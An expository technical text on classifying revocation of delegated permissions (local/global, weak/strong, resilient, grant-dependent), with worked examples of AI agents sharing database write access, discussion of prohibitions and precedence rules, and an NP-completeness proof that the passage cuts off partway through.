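# Classifying revocation by propagation, dominance, resilience and grant dependency

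## Delegated permissions, grant graphs and the four distinctions

In computer security, access control determines who may do what to a resource, such as read a file or write to a database. Revocation is the withdrawal of a permission. When a single administrator grants every permission, revoking one is as simple as removing a name from a list. It gets harder when holders can pass a permission on. By the time the original grantor wants to revoke it, the permission may have been passed on several times, and some of the later recipients may have received it from more than one grantor.

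Withdrawing a delegated permission raises four questions, and researchers distinguish two basic answers to each. Propagation is whether those who received the permission through the holder also lose it. Dominance is whether a second grant to the same holder, from somebody else, still counts. Resilience is whether anyone can immediately grant the permission again. Grant dependency is about who may order the withdrawal. Much of the early work concerned people sharing database tables, but the same questions arise when programs or AI agents pass permissions to one another.

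### Principals and grants

A *principal* is any party that can hold a permission or pass one on. *Modelling Delegation and Revocation Schemes in IDP* (Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues, 2014) counts users and running processes as principals. An AI agent that acts under its own identity also fits the definition. Every resource has a *source of authority*, which is the principal with full power over it and normally its owner. Every valid permission on the resource must trace back to that principal. A *grant* is a recorded permission from one principal to another.

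A grant can contain two rights. The *access right* lets its holder use the resource. The *delegation right* lets its holder pass on both the permission and the delegation right itself, and whoever has it also has the access right. Griffiths and Wade (1976) already separate the two in *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System*, which works out the permissions for System R, a database system at IBM. A System R user who creates a table can let another user read it, with or without what they call the grant option. Without the option, the recipient can read the table but cannot pass the permission on. A user can hold some permissions with the option and others without it. In one of their examples, a user X can pass on the permission to read a table but not the permission to insert rows, because X's only grant of the insert permission came without the option.

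Cramer and colleagues write each entry in the record as (i, j, a, o, b₁, b₂), where principal i permits or forbids principal j to perform action a on object o. b₁ marks whether the entry is a permission or a prohibition, and b₂ marks whether it includes the delegation right. In their framework, rights over different actions and objects do not affect one another, so we can study one action on one object at a time. Each grant is then an arrow from i to j, marked to show whether it includes the delegation right, and these arrows make up the grant graph if we leave prohibitions aside.

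Each arrow in the grant graph has to record the grantor. A database can check whether X may read a table using only a record that X holds the permission, but to revoke a grant it also needs a record of who gave X the permission. Griffiths and Wade therefore had to enlarge their records from two entries for each user and table, which were enough without revocation, to as many as two for each combination of user, table and grantor.

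Chains of grants form because an owner cannot, or does not want to, approve every user personally. *A Rule-Based Framework for Role-Based Delegation and Revocation* (Zhang, Ahn and Chu, 2003) describes a police department whose director wants two project teams to share information. The director delegates to a colleague, who delegates in turn to her staff. Without delegation, a security officer would have to take part in every such step, in an organization that works around the clock. However, the person who starts a chain may no longer know who receives access at the end of it.

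### Rooted chains and independent grantors

Suppose that a person, H, owns a database and lets AI agents write to it. H grants the permission to agents A and B. A grants it to C and to E. E grants it to C as well, and C grants it to D. All of these grants include the delegation right:

H → A, H → B, A → C, A → E, E → C, C → D

A second version of the case has one more grant, B → C, also with the delegation right.

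H is the source of authority. A *rooted chain* for a principal is an unbroken series of grants from the source of authority to that principal, each with the delegation right. Cramer and colleagues write this as a sequence (p₁, …, pₙ), where p₁ is the source of authority, pₙ is the principal, and each pₖ has made a grant with the delegation right to pₖ₊₁. A principal can pass the permission on if and only if it has at least one such chain. For access alone, the last grant need not include the delegation right. If C had given D a grant without it, D could write to the database but could not let anyone else do so.

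The *connectivity property* requires every grant in the record to come from a principal that has a rooted chain. A grant from anyone else has no authority behind it.

Every grantor needs a rooted chain, not just a grant from somebody, because grants can run in circles. Suppose D grants the permission back to C, and the grants from A and E to C then disappear. C and D still have grants from each other, but neither has any connection to H. The connectivity property rules this out because D has no rooted chain, so D's grant to C cannot stand. Griffiths and Wade saw this problem in 1976 and concluded that a correct procedure has to trace grants back to the creator of the table.

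Tracing back also shows whether two grantors are separate sources. An *independent grantor* has a rooted chain that does not pass through the revoker, so independence is always relative to a particular principal. In the table below, the revoker is A.

| Principal | Rooted chains in the first version | Chain that B → C adds | Independent of A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | H | none | yes |
| A | H → A | none | no |
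| B | H → B | none | yes |
| E | H → A → E | none | no |
| C | H → A → C; H → A → E → C | H → B → C | only in the second version |
| D | H → A → C → D; H → A → E → C → D | H → B → C → D | only in the second version |

In the first version, C has grants from two different agents, but both chains run through A because E got its own permission from A. A therefore can't tell from the number of C's grants whether C has a source independent of A. B's grant does not depend on A, because B got the permission directly from H.

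Dependence is not symmetric. E depends on A, but A does not depend on E, so A would count as an independent grantor if E revoked C's permission. Every rooted chain starts at H, so under this definition every other grantor is dependent when H, the source of authority, revokes a permission.

### Why one rule for revocation is not enough

Suppose H withdraws the grant to A. Because A has no other grant, it loses its only rooted chain, and its grants to C and E immediately violate the connectivity property. Either those grants must be revoked too, along with any that depend on them, or a principal with a rooted chain must replace A as their grantor.

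Which of these is right depends on why H is revoking. Cramer and colleagues give the two standard cases. In the first, an employee moves to another post in the company and no longer needs the permission. The employee has done nothing wrong, so it makes sense to leave in place the permissions they gave to others. In the second, a user has abused the permission and the grantor no longer trusts them. It then makes sense to also remove the permissions the user passed on, since their choice of recipients deserves little trust either.

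The same two cases arise with H's agents. If H merely moves A to a different task, C, D and E may be halfway through useful work on the database, and cutting them off achieves nothing. If H finds that A has been writing false records, then E, whom A chose, is suspect, and so is E's grant to C. Using the severe rule when A has only been reassigned removes authority that should have survived (*over-revocation*). Using the lenient rule when A has been dishonest leaves authority that should have been removed (*under-revocation*).

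Over-revocation also causes problems, though under-revocation is the more obvious danger. *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases* (Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia, 1997) discusses an employee whose responsibilities change on promotion. If revoking the employee's old permissions also deletes every grant the employee made, and every grant that followed from those, somebody has to issue them all again. In the meantime, application programs that relied on the deleted permissions stop being valid. An administrator who has dealt with this once might well hesitate to revoke permissions again.

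### The four distinctions

Each distinction answers one of the four questions.

- *Propagation*: a local revocation takes the permission only from its target, while a global one also takes it from those who held it only through the target.
- *Dominance*: a weak revocation leaves in place the grants that others have made to the target, while a strong one also removes those from grantors who depend on the revoker.
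- *Resilience*: later grants to the same target can undo a non-resilient revocation, but not a resilient one.
- *Grant dependency*: under a grant-dependent rule only the original grantor may revoke, while under a grant-independent rule certain others may do so too, such as those higher in the chain.

Propagation is the choice that H faced over A. Dominance comes up when A withdraws its grant to C but E's grant to C, which A may not know about, is still on the record. Griffiths and Wade noticed this difficulty in their own system, where a user who revokes a grant cannot predict whether users further down the chain will keep the permission, because the revoking user cannot inspect the other grants that the target has received. In the second version of the case, A could revoke C's permission, expect D to lose it too, and be wrong because of a grant from B that A never saw.

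Resilience concerns whether A can regain a permission after H has removed it. B still has the delegation right, and an ordinary record of grants does not stop B, or anyone else with that right, from giving A the same permission again. B might do this in good faith. Bertino and colleagues point out that where several users can administer the same object, one of them may mistakenly grant access to somebody who should never have it. Their remedy is to record an explicit prohibition.

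Grant dependency matters most when the misbehaving user is far from the owner. Suppose D misbehaves, and D's only grant came from C. Under a grant-dependent rule, H cannot revoke that grant directly, so H must either persuade C to act or revoke a grant further up the chain and rely on propagation to reach D. In *Framework for Role-Based Delegation Models*, Barka and Sandhu note that if only the original grantor may revoke, removing an offender can take as long as that grantor takes to act. Removal can be quick if others may also revoke, but Barka and Sandhu expect some friction between colleagues who cancel each other's decisions.

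In *Revocations*, Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues (2001) introduced the first three of the four distinctions, propagation, dominance and resilience, as the dimensions of a classification. Each dimension has two options, so the classification contains eight types of revocation. Cramer and colleagues judged the paper rather informal, and later authors supplied exact definitions.

The classification grew out of schemes in existing database systems. Griffiths and Wade had described a revocation that spreads down the chain but spares anyone who also holds the permission from an independent source. Bertino and colleagues added a revocation that does not spread, and prohibitions that block a grant without deleting it. According to Cramer and Casini, in *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, the 2001 framework inherited design decisions from these systems, often without fully justifying them. They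 also use "strong" differently from the framework, to mean a revocation that outweighs grants from every other grantor, dependent or not. "Overriding" is a less confusing name for this.

Barka and Sandhu introduced grant dependency in 2000, the year before the classification appeared. In 2003, Zhang and colleagues combined it with propagation and dominance in a model of delegation between holders of organizational roles. They left out resilience because their model has no prohibitions. Their scheme therefore also has eight types of revocation, but a different set of eight from the classification's. Combining all four distinctions would give sixteen types, which neither paper sets out.

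Zhang and colleagues considered the 2001 classification insufficient for their purposes, partly because it did not include grant-independent revocation. This type was probably missing because the classification was based on the systems of Griffiths and Wade and of Bertino and colleagues, in which users could revoke only the grants they had made themselves. There was therefore little reason to classify revocations by who performed them.

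## Deleting a grant: local or global, weak or strong

The simplest way to revoke a permission is to delete a grant from the record. A deletion can be local or global, and weak or strong, which gives four types. These make up half of the 2001 classification, and the other four types use prohibitions instead.

Hagström and colleagues described each type by conditions that must hold after the revocation. Ten years later, Aucher, Barker and colleagues restated these conditions in *Dynamics in Delegation and Revocation Schemes* and wrote a program for each delete in a formal logic. Cramer and colleagues set out the deletes as numbered steps in 2014. The procedures below follow those steps, except that strong global delete follows the program in the same paper, which differs from the prose. In each procedure, i is the revoker, j is the target, and k is any principal to whom j has passed the permission.

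### Weak local delete and its replacement grants

A weak local delete has three steps:

1. Delete the grant from i to j.
2. If j no longer has a rooted chain, delete every grant that j has made.
3. For each grant from j to k that step 2 removed, issue a grant from i to k with the same rights.

It may seem odd that a revocation hands out new grants. Suppose H revokes A in the first version of the running example. A's grants to C and E then violate the connectivity property and have to go. If the procedure ended at step 2, C, D and E would all lose access and the revocation would not be local. H therefore takes over as grantor. The chain H → A → C becomes H → C, H → A → E becomes H → E, and the record now reads:

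H → B, H → C, H → E, E → C, C → D

Only A has lost access. C and E now have their grants directly from H, and D still has its grant from C. The 2001 conditions, as Aucher and colleagues restate them, require that everyone except the target keep their permissions, though their grantors may change. Changing the grantor loses some information. A chose E, but the record now shows that H did, which could mislead anyone who later investigates A's choices.

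The revoker i always has the authority to issue these replacements, which requires a rooted chain to i that does not run through j. If every rooted chain to i ran through j, each would reach j before i, so j would have a rooted chain that did not depend on i's grant. Then j would not have lost its delegation right, and nothing would need replacing.

It is less clear how many replacements the revoker should issue. The 2014 steps replace every grant the target had made. *Technical report of "The Knowledge Base Paradigm Applied to Delegation Revocation"* (Cramer, Baniasadi and Van Hertum, 2019) gives similar steps in prose, but under its formal rule the revoker issues a replacement only to a principal that would otherwise lose its last valid grant. Under that rule, H needs to issue a grant only to E, because E can then continue to support C.

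Both versions leave the same agents with access, but they can lead to different results later. Suppose H next revokes E with a weak global delete, which spreads down the chain. Under the 2014 steps, C keeps the permission because it has its own grant from H. Under the 2019 rule, C depends entirely on E, so C and D both lose the permission.

### Weak global delete

A weak global delete issues no replacements:

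1. Delete the grant from i to j.
2. If any principal has now lost its last rooted chain, delete every grant that it has made. Repeat this step until no such grant is left.

When H revokes A in this way, A loses its only rooted chain, so its grants to C and E are deleted. E then has no rooted chain either, so its grant to C is deleted. C has lost both grants it received, so its grant to D is deleted too. Only H → B remains, and B is the only agent that can still write to the database.

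Because step 2 tests for a rooted chain, it would also clear away a circle of grants between C and D.

Bertino and colleagues called System R's version of this revocation *cascading*, and their own forerunner of the local delete *noncascading*.

Suppose A revokes C instead. This deletes A's grant to C, but C keeps its delegation right through the chain H → A → E → C, so its grant to D also stays and nobody loses access. A weak local delete has the same result.

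That may be what A wants. According to Aucher and colleagues, the 2001 paper justifies weak global delete with the case of a revoker who no longer trusts the target but still trusts others to judge it for themselves. E has made its own judgment of C, so C keeps the permission. If A wants C to lose it, neither weak delete will help.

The two weak deletes give different results if E's grant to C does not include the delegation right. After A withdraws its own grant, C can still write to the database but can no longer let anyone else do so, so C's grant to D must be deleted. Under a weak local delete, A issues D a replacement grant and everybody can still write. Under a weak global delete, D loses access while C, the agent whose rights A meant to revoke, can still write. This can happen even if C's misconduct was the only reason for the revocation and D did nothing wrong.

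### Strong local and strong global delete

A strong local delete adds one step, the second, to the weak version:

1. Delete the grant from i to j.
2. Delete every other grant to j whose grantor is not independent of i.
3. If j no longer has a rooted chain, delete every grant that j has made.
4. For each grant from j to k that step 3 removed, issue a grant from i to k with the same rights.

Suppose A revokes C with this procedure in the first version of the example. E depends on A, so step 2 removes E's grant to C. C now has no chain. Its grant to D goes, and A issues D a replacement. The record becomes:

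H → A, H → B, A → E, A → D

Only C has lost access. A did not need to know about E's grant to C, as long as the system that carries out the revocation can see the whole record. D now holds its permission from A, although A may never have dealt with D before.

A strong global delete issues no replacements, and it applies the rule about dependent grantors further down the chain as well:

1. Delete the grant from i to j.
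2. If any principal has now lost its last rooted chain, delete every grant that it has made.
3. If any principal has lost a grant during this revocation, delete its other grants from grantors who are not independent of i.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until they remove nothing more.

When A revokes its grant to C, step 3 also removes E's grant to C, because E depends on A. C then has no rooted chain, so its grant to D is also removed, and both C and D lose access. E keeps its own permission, including the delegation right. Because a delete leaves no prohibition, E could immediately grant C the permission again.

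The results change in the second version of the example, where B has also granted the permission to C. Either strong delete by A still removes the grants to C from A and E, but A cannot remove B's grant, because B is independent of A. C can therefore still write to the database, and D also keeps its access.

No delete by A can remove the delegation right from a principal that has a rooted chain avoiding A. A issued none of the grants in such a chain, so it cannot delete them directly. Every grantor in the chain is independent of A, so the rule about dependent grantors never applies to these grants. A's delete also cannot remove a grant by leaving its grantor without a chain, because the earlier part of the same chain still supports that grantor.

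B's grant to C also limits how far the deletion spreads when H removes A with a weak global delete. The command deletes A's grants to C and E, as well as E's grant to C, but C still has access through H → B → C. A and E lose access, while B, C and D keep it. In the first version, the same command would have left only B with access.

### No grantor is independent of the source of authority

An independent grantor protects C against A. This protection does not work against H, because every rooted chain begins with H and so no grantor is independent of it.

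This includes H itself. Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues note in *Resilient Delegation Revocation with Precedence for Predecessors is NP-Complete* that no principal is independent of itself, because every chain ending at a principal contains that principal.

The 2014 program by Cramer and colleagues does not quite follow this rule, because it lists the source as independent of every principal, including itself. The 2019 program by Cramer and colleagues adds an exception for the source. Without that exception, a strong global delete by H could spare grants that H had made directly to agents further down the chain.

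When H, the source of authority, uses a strong delete, it removes every grant to the target, as an overriding revocation would. Suppose B had also granted the permission to A. If H then revoked A with either weak delete, A and everyone below A would keep the permission through H → B → A. A strong delete would also remove B's grant, so A would lose access.

All four procedures start from a grant that the revoker has made to the target. H has never granted anything to C, so H has no grant to delete. H could get around this by issuing a grant to C and then revoking it with a strong delete. In the second version, this would remove H's new grant and the grants to C from A, B and E. With the global form, D would also lose access, while A, B and E would keep theirs. A grant-independent rule would let H revoke C's permission without first issuing a grant.

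### How far down a strong global delete reaches

Published accounts of strong global delete differ on how to treat principals below the target who also hold a grant from someone else. When H revokes A in the second version of the running example, A and E lose the permission, so their grants to C are deleted. C also has a grant from B, who depends on H, as every grantor does. The accounts differ on whether B's grant to C is deleted too.

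In the text of their 2014 paper, Cramer and colleagues describe removing additional grants only from a principal "who loses her delegation right". C keeps its delegation right through B, so B's grant would stay, and C and D would keep access. The program in the same paper is broader and removes additional grants from anyone who has lost any grant during the revocation, if the grantors depend on the revoker. C has lost two grants, so the program also removes B's grant, and C and D lose access.

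The 2001 classification uses the broader rule. As Aucher and colleagues restate it, grants from other users to the target "or any descendant of j" stay intact if they are independent of the revoker. Otherwise, only the part that a chain independent of the revoker can support may remain. C is a descendant of A, and no such chain exists when the revoker is H. Cramer and colleagues explain in 2014 that they wrote the broader rule into their program to match the 2001 definition.

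The narrower wording also fails on a simpler case. When A revokes C in the first version, C still has E's grant after step 1 and keeps its delegation right. Taken literally, the 2014 prose would leave E's grant in place, so a strong global delete would remove nobody, while a strong local delete would remove C. It makes little sense for the global form to be weaker than the local one, so the prose is probably an inexact summary. The wording does work if the target's remaining grants lack the delegation right, because the target then loses that right at step 1.

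In the 2019 report, Cramer and colleagues describe a principal who "loses a permission", which could still suggest the narrower reading. Their formal rule is clearer, and applies whenever a principal loses a grant, even if another grant gives that principal the same permission.

This agrees with Cramer and Casini's 2017 critique. In their example, a user grants a permission to two others, one of whom also grants it to the other. The running example has the same pattern, since A has granted the permission to both C and E, and E has granted it to C. If A revokes E with a strong global delete, C loses E's grant. That loss also removes A's own grant to C, because A is not independent of itself. C and D lose access even though A never asked to withdraw its grant to C.

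The restated 2001 conditions do not settle this case, because they cover only grants that descendants receive from users other than the revoker. The 2019 program does settle it, because it allows no principal to be independent of itself. For grants from third parties, such as B's grant to C when H revokes A, the restated conditions and both programs give the same result. The 2017 critique is therefore right that, under the classification, a strong global delete can remove a downstream principal that has another grant.

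The rule itself is harder to defend. Cramer and Casini object that strong and weak deletes should differ only if somebody else has also granted the permission to the target. Only A has granted it to E, so A's weak and strong global deletes of E should have the same result. But C and D keep access after the weak delete, when only E loses it, and all three lose access after the strong one. C and D would have kept access even then if A had acted before E made its grant to C.

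Cramer and colleagues already doubted in 2014 that a real system should work this way. They saw no reason to remove someone who has a chain independent of the distrusted principal merely because that person also has a chain through that principal. C is in this position when H revokes A for misconduct, since B has vouched for C separately. Even if H should suspect anyone A chose, whoever else chose them, H can make that judgment about C separately, without building it into every strong global delete.

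They therefore preferred a version that removes only the grants that dependent grantors made to the target, then spreads like a weak global delete. Aucher and colleagues' program for strong global delete also limits the extra deletions to grants made to the target, although the accompanying conditions are broader. This version looks like the better rule for a new system, but it repairs the 2001 definition and so departs from it.

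### Choosing a delete by its outcome

A revoker usually knows what result it wants, such as removing C without interrupting D. Cramer and colleagues showed in 2019 that software can work backwards from such a result. The user describes who should lose a right and who should keep it, and the program finds every single revocation that would achieve this. The user can also assign a penalty to each change in permissions and look for the option with the lowest penalty. In the first version of the example, A can remove C and keep D only with a strong local delete of C. In the second version, no delete by A can do this, because B's grant keeps C in place.

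The same software can check that revocations leave a valid record. The specification was too complex for an automated theorem prover to prove that revocation always preserves the connectivity property, so the researchers checked every case with up to eight principals and found no violation. This does not prove the property for larger systems, though they note that design errors tend to show up in small ones.

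The table below lists the agents that keep access after each delete. H always keeps it. Each row starts from the first version of the example unless it mentions an extra grant. The strong global column follows the 2001 definition. The narrower version that Cramer and colleagues preferred would change two entries in that column. A, B, C and D would keep access when A revokes E, and B, C and D would keep it when H revokes A after B has granted to C.

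| Revocation | Weak local | Weak global | Strong local | Strong global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A revokes C | A, B, C, D, E | A, B, C, D, E | A, B, D, E | A, B, E |
| A revokes C, with B → C added | A, B, C, D, E | A, B, C, D, E | A, B, C, D, E | A, B, C, D, E |
| A revokes E | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D | A, B |
| H revokes A | B, C, D, E | B | B, C, D, E | B |
| H revokes A, with B → C added | B, C, D, E | B, C, D | B, C, D, E | B |
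| H revokes A, with B → A added | A, B, C, D, E | A, B, C, D, E | B, C, D, E | B |

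## Prohibitions: revocations that block later grants

None of the four deletes blocks later grants to the same target. A *negative authorization*, or prohibition, is an entry by which one principal forbids another to hold the permission. Until somebody lifts it, it stays in the record and makes certain grants *inactive*, meaning they remain in the record but give no rights.

The other four types in the 2001 classification use prohibitions and are again weak or strong and local or global. According to Cramer and colleagues' 2019 report, Hagström and colleagues intended prohibitions both to make a revocation resilient and to suspend somebody temporarily without destroying the record of who granted what. Several later disagreements come from using one kind of entry for both purposes.

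The target of a prohibition need not hold the permission yet. H can prohibit an agent it distrusts in advance. Cramer and colleagues called this a denial in their 2016 paper. H can also prohibit C without first granting it the permission.

In the 2014 version of the framework, anyone with the delegation right can also issue prohibitions. In the 2019 version, each grant has separate marks for the right to pass the permission on and the right to prohibit. H could then let B block other agents without letting B appoint any, which would suit an agent whose only job is to monitor the others.

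### Suspending an agent without deleting its grants

In Cramer and colleagues' 2014 procedures, a prohibition from i to j directly cancels only i's own grants to j. To perform a weak global negative revocation, i therefore only has to record a prohibition against j. The other effects follow because a grant has effect only if its grantor has an active rooted chain, which is one where no member has prohibited the next.

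Suppose H prohibits A in this way in the first version of the running example. H's grant to A becomes *directly* inactive. A's grants to C and E become *indirectly* inactive because A no longer has an active chain, even though nobody has prohibited C or E. E's grant to C and C's grant to D become indirectly inactive for the same reason. Only B can still write to the database, just as after a weak global delete, but all six grants are still in the record.

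A weak local negative has a second step:

1. Record a prohibition from i to j.
2. For each grant from j to k that step 1 made inactive, issue a grant from i to k with the same rights.

Here H issues grants to C and E. E's grant to C and C's grant to D become active again, and only A loses access. The 2019 steps also cover a target that still has a lesser permission from someone else. If the target can still make a weaker version of one of its inactive grants, the procedure issues the strongest version the target is entitled to make.

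To undo a weak global negative, H deletes the prohibition, and every grant it had made inactive takes effect again. A weak global delete is much harder to reverse. If H deletes the grant to A and later issues a new one, A can write again, but C, D and E cannot until somebody grants them the permission again. Aucher and colleagues therefore describe the negative types as having the same outcome as the deletes but being easier to reverse.

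Undoing a local negative takes more care because the system must also delete the replacement grants. The 2014 procedure labels each replacement with the prohibition that caused it, so that the system can delete both together. Without the labels, C and E would still have grants directly from H after A regained access. If H later removed A with a weak global delete, C, D and E would all keep their access.

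### Which entry wins

Suppose A prohibits C's access while E's grant to C is still in the record. The prohibition and the grant now conflict. Hagström and colleagues considered letting either one take precedence, but left the choice open.

Under *positive precedence*, A's prohibition cancels A's own grant to C, but grants from others remain in effect. Under *negative precedence*, a single prohibition overrides every grant to the same target, from any grantor.

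Weak and strong prohibitions differ only under positive precedence. There, a weak prohibition by A cancels only A's grant to C, while a strong one also cancels E's, because E depends on A. B's grant in the second version of the example survives both. Under negative precedence, even a weak prohibition by A cancels the grants from A, E and B. Both kinds of prohibition then have the effect of an overriding revocation, leaving two negative types instead of four.

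Under positive precedence, the system may have to record several prohibitions to give one revocation the strong effect. Cramer and colleagues describe a version by Aucher and colleagues in which A's strong prohibition of C also adds a prohibition from E to C. The record then shows E objecting to an agent that E had chosen.

Restatements of the 2001 paper differ on the precedence rule. The 2014 and 2019 papers assume positive precedence. Aucher and colleagues state that prohibitions dominate, but their formula for a rooted chain follows positive precedence, because a grant fails only if the same grantor has also prohibited the same principal.

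Positive precedence weakens the first of the two reasons for having prohibitions. Cramer and colleagues concluded in 2019 that it removes resilience and leaves temporary suspension as the only use. Their conclusion is right for weak prohibitions, since E or B can grant C the permission again, but it seems too sweeping for strong ones. In the 2016 paper's account, A's strong prohibition cancels any grant to C from a grantor who depends on A, regardless of which entry came first.

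Negative precedence gives full resilience, but it also gives a lot of power to people far down the chain. *Resolving Conflicts in Authorization Delegations* (Ruan and Varadharajan, 2002) describes a company chairman who creates a file and gives the members of an executive committee the right to read it and to pass that right on. The members pass it to their managers. If every prohibition wins, a manager can forbid a committee member, or even the chairman, to read the file. An owner who expects this might prefer not to delegate at all.

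Their remedy was to rank grantors by their place in the chain. If one principal has passed the permission to another, directly or through others, the earlier principal's entries outweigh the later one's when both concern the same third principal. The later principal also cannot issue entries against the earlier one. The owner comes first in every chain, so nobody can overrule the owner. Where neither grantor comes before the other, as with A and B, the system's users choose a rule. An outweighed entry stays in the record and takes effect again if someone revokes the entry that outweighed it.

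This rule resembles the 2001 sense of "strong", but it uses a different test for who counts as subordinate. Suppose A prohibits D in the second version of the example. D's only grant comes from C, which has the permission through both A and B. For Ruan and Varadharajan, one path from A to C is enough to rank A above C, so D loses access. Under the 2001 test, C is independent of A because it has a chain through B, so D keeps access. The 2001 test seems better because it lets D's grant survive on the basis of B's separate decision to trust C.

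### Three degrees of dominance

In the 2001 framework, then, the force of a revocation depends partly on its type and partly on a setting of the whole system. Cramer and colleagues had removed this dependence in a framework that they published in 2015, by making the rule for conflicts part of the revocation itself. The person who revokes chooses one of three degrees of dominance:

- A *weak* revocation affects only the revoker's own grants to the target.
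- A *predecessor-takes-precedence* revocation also affects grants from those who depend on the revoker. This is "strong" in the 2001 sense.
- An *overriding* revocation affects every grant to the target, including those from independent grantors.

The table shows which agents keep access after a global prohibition against C. H always keeps it.

| Prohibition | Weak | Predecessor-takes-precedence | Overriding |
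|---|---|---|---|
| A prohibits C | A, B, C, D, E | A, B, E | A, B, E |
| A prohibits C, and B grants to C before or after | A, B, C, D, E | A, B, C, D, E | A, B, E |
| H prohibits C, with B → C in the record | A, B, C, D, E | A, B, E | A, B, E |

The second row shows a limit on resilience. A's predecessor-takes-precedence prohibition stops E, but not B, from restoring C's access. Only an overriding prohibition blocks later grants from everyone. H doesn't need an overriding prohibition because no grantor is independent of H.

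An overriding revocation by anyone other than H can cancel decisions by people whose authority did not come from that person. The later frameworks therefore make overriding revocation a separate permission, alongside the access right and the delegation right. Cramer and Casini describe how the source of authority can grant this permission to others, who can pass it on. H could give it to one trusted supervisor and withhold it from every agent that only delegates work.

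### From eight schemes to ten

Cramer and Casini concluded that a revocation cannot be both weak and resilient. If A weakly prohibits C, and B later grants C the permission, B's grant would have to stand because the revocation was weak and fail because it was resilient. The prohibition does block later grants from A to C, but A could achieve that by not making any.

Hagström and colleagues defended weak prohibitions as a means of temporary suspension. H might want to suspend A during an investigation and then restore A's whole branch in one step. Cramer and Casini replied that a better kind of delete could also achieve this. If H deletes only its own grant to A and keeps the grants further down the chain on record as inactive, a new grant from H to A reactivates them all.

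The reply deals with the suspension, but it also changes what happens after a revocation that H meant to be final. Suppose H revokes A's permission with that intent, then a year later grants it again for an unrelated task. Under the revised delete, A's old grants to C and E become active again, along with everything that depended on them, even if H has forgotten them. With separate operations for deletion and suspension, H could have chosen in advance whether the old grants would return. If a system adopts the revised delete, it would help to show H the dormant grants before reviving them.

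The 2015 framework also dropped the delete for the two more powerful degrees of dominance. Cramer and Casini explain why with a case that also applies to the running example. Suppose H gives B the right to make overriding revocations, and B uses it to delete H's grant to A. Later H discovers that B was not trustworthy and takes this right away. H's grant to A is still missing, and nothing in the record shows it ever existed. If B had used a prohibition, the grant would still be there and could take effect again once B's prohibition lapsed.

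Predecessor-takes-precedence and overriding revocations are therefore prohibitions whether or not they are resilient. A resilient prohibition cancels both earlier and later grants, while a non-resilient one cancels only earlier grants. The system must track the order of entries, so the 2015 framework gave each one a time stamp.

A third degree of dominance would raise the 2001 total of eight schemes to twelve. Weak resilient revocation makes no sense in either its local or its global form, which removes two and leaves ten: two weak deletes, four predecessor-takes-precedence prohibitions and four overriding ones.

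### Can a prohibition become inactive?

If B issues a prohibition against A and later loses the right to issue it, the prohibition could either lapse or remain in force. Hagström and colleagues did not let prohibitions become inactive, because they held that no revocation should leave anybody with more permissions than before.

Cramer and Casini object that the 2001 framework does not achieve this aim, because it allows prohibitions to be deleted, which can have the same effect. Their example also shows that the rule produces inconsistent results. Suppose that negative precedence applies and that B, who has the right to prohibit, has prohibited A. H wants to take that right away from B. If H uses a delete, B's prohibition is deleted too, and A regains access. If H issues a prohibition instead, B's own prohibition stays active because the rule protects it, and A remains locked out.

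H's actions in the two cases should affect A in the same way, because nobody has made a new grant and the resilience of H's action should not matter until someone does. Cramer and Casini later applied this requirement to whole frameworks as one of their formal tests. In practice, the result is worse than an inconsistency, because the more lasting measure against B preserves the harm that B has done to A.

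In the revised frameworks, a prohibition becomes inactive when its issuer loses the right to issue it. A revocation can therefore give someone access, but only if it removes the right to make overriding revocations. Cramer and Casini consider this desirable, and for malicious prohibitions it clearly is. This is less clear if B had good grounds for blocking A before B became unreliable. H should then first review B's prohibitions and reissue the sound ones in its own name.

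Prohibitions also create a technical problem when they form a circle. Suppose H gives A and B the right to make overriding revocations, and each uses it to take that right away from the other. Either prohibition, if active, means that the other was issued without the right to do so, and the rules do not determine which one stands. Cramer and Casini treat the undecided entries in such circles as having no effect, so those directly affected have no access until someone resolves the conflict.

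### Two prohibitions that fail together

The 2001 definitions have a more serious flaw, which appears when several people distrust the same principal. Take the second version of the example, and suppose that A and B have each issued a strong prohibition against D. D's only grant comes from C, and every chain to C runs through A or through B:

H → A → C → D, H → A → E → C → D, H → B → C → D

Every chain of grants to D passes through an agent that has prohibited D, so D should not have access, but under the 2001 definitions it does. A's prohibition cancels C's grant to D only if C depends on A, but C also has a chain through B. B's prohibition cancels the grant only if C depends on B, but C also has a chain through A. Each prohibition fails because of a chain that the other should have blocked. Cramer and colleagues pointed this out in 2016 and called it a security threat.

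The same definitions had another gap. Suppose that only A has prohibited D, and that H has suspended B. C's chain through B no longer gives C any rights. According to Cramer and colleagues, the chain would still count under the 2001 test of independence, so D would keep access. Aucher and colleagues had already closed this gap in 2011 by requiring that there be no prohibitions between neighbouring members of the chain. Their version still fails when A and B both prohibit D, because it too checks one revoker at a time.

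The 2015 framework solved this by judging each chain as a whole. A *good delegation chain* is a sequence v₀, …, vₙ in which v₀ is the source of authority, each vᵢ has made a grant to vᵢ₊₁, and no vᵢ has prohibited any vⱼ with i ≤ j. A principal has access if at least one good chain leads to it. When both A and B have prohibited D, no good chain leads to D, so the two prohibitions together deny it access.

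### Why the safe rule is hard to compute

Without prohibitions, the system can easily find out who has access by starting at H, following the arrows and marking every agent it reaches, without recording the routes. Under the safe rule, the route matters. If only A has prohibited D in the second version, C has access by three chains, but only H → B → C can continue to D. A system that had recorded only H → A → C for C's access would wrongly refuse D. In a large graph with many prohibitions, the number of routes that might matter can grow exponentially.

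Cramer and colleagues proved in 2016 that, with global and resilient predecessor-takes-precedence prohibitions, it is NP-complete to decide whether a given principal has access from the source of authority and all the grants and prohibitions. Anyone can check a proposed good chain quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one, or rules one out, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the record. Such a method would also let us solve every other problem in NP in polynomial time.

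The proof translates a standard NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about access. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses, each with three literals, where a literal is a variable or its negation. The task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes at least one literal true in every clause. The translation works as follows:

1. For each variable, create one principal for "true" and one for "false". Arrange the grants so that any chain from the source passes through exactly one of the two.
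2. After these, create three principals for each clause, one for each literal. Arrange the grants so that the chain passes through exactly one of the three.
3. Let each variable's "true" and "false" principals prohibit the literals that those values would make false.

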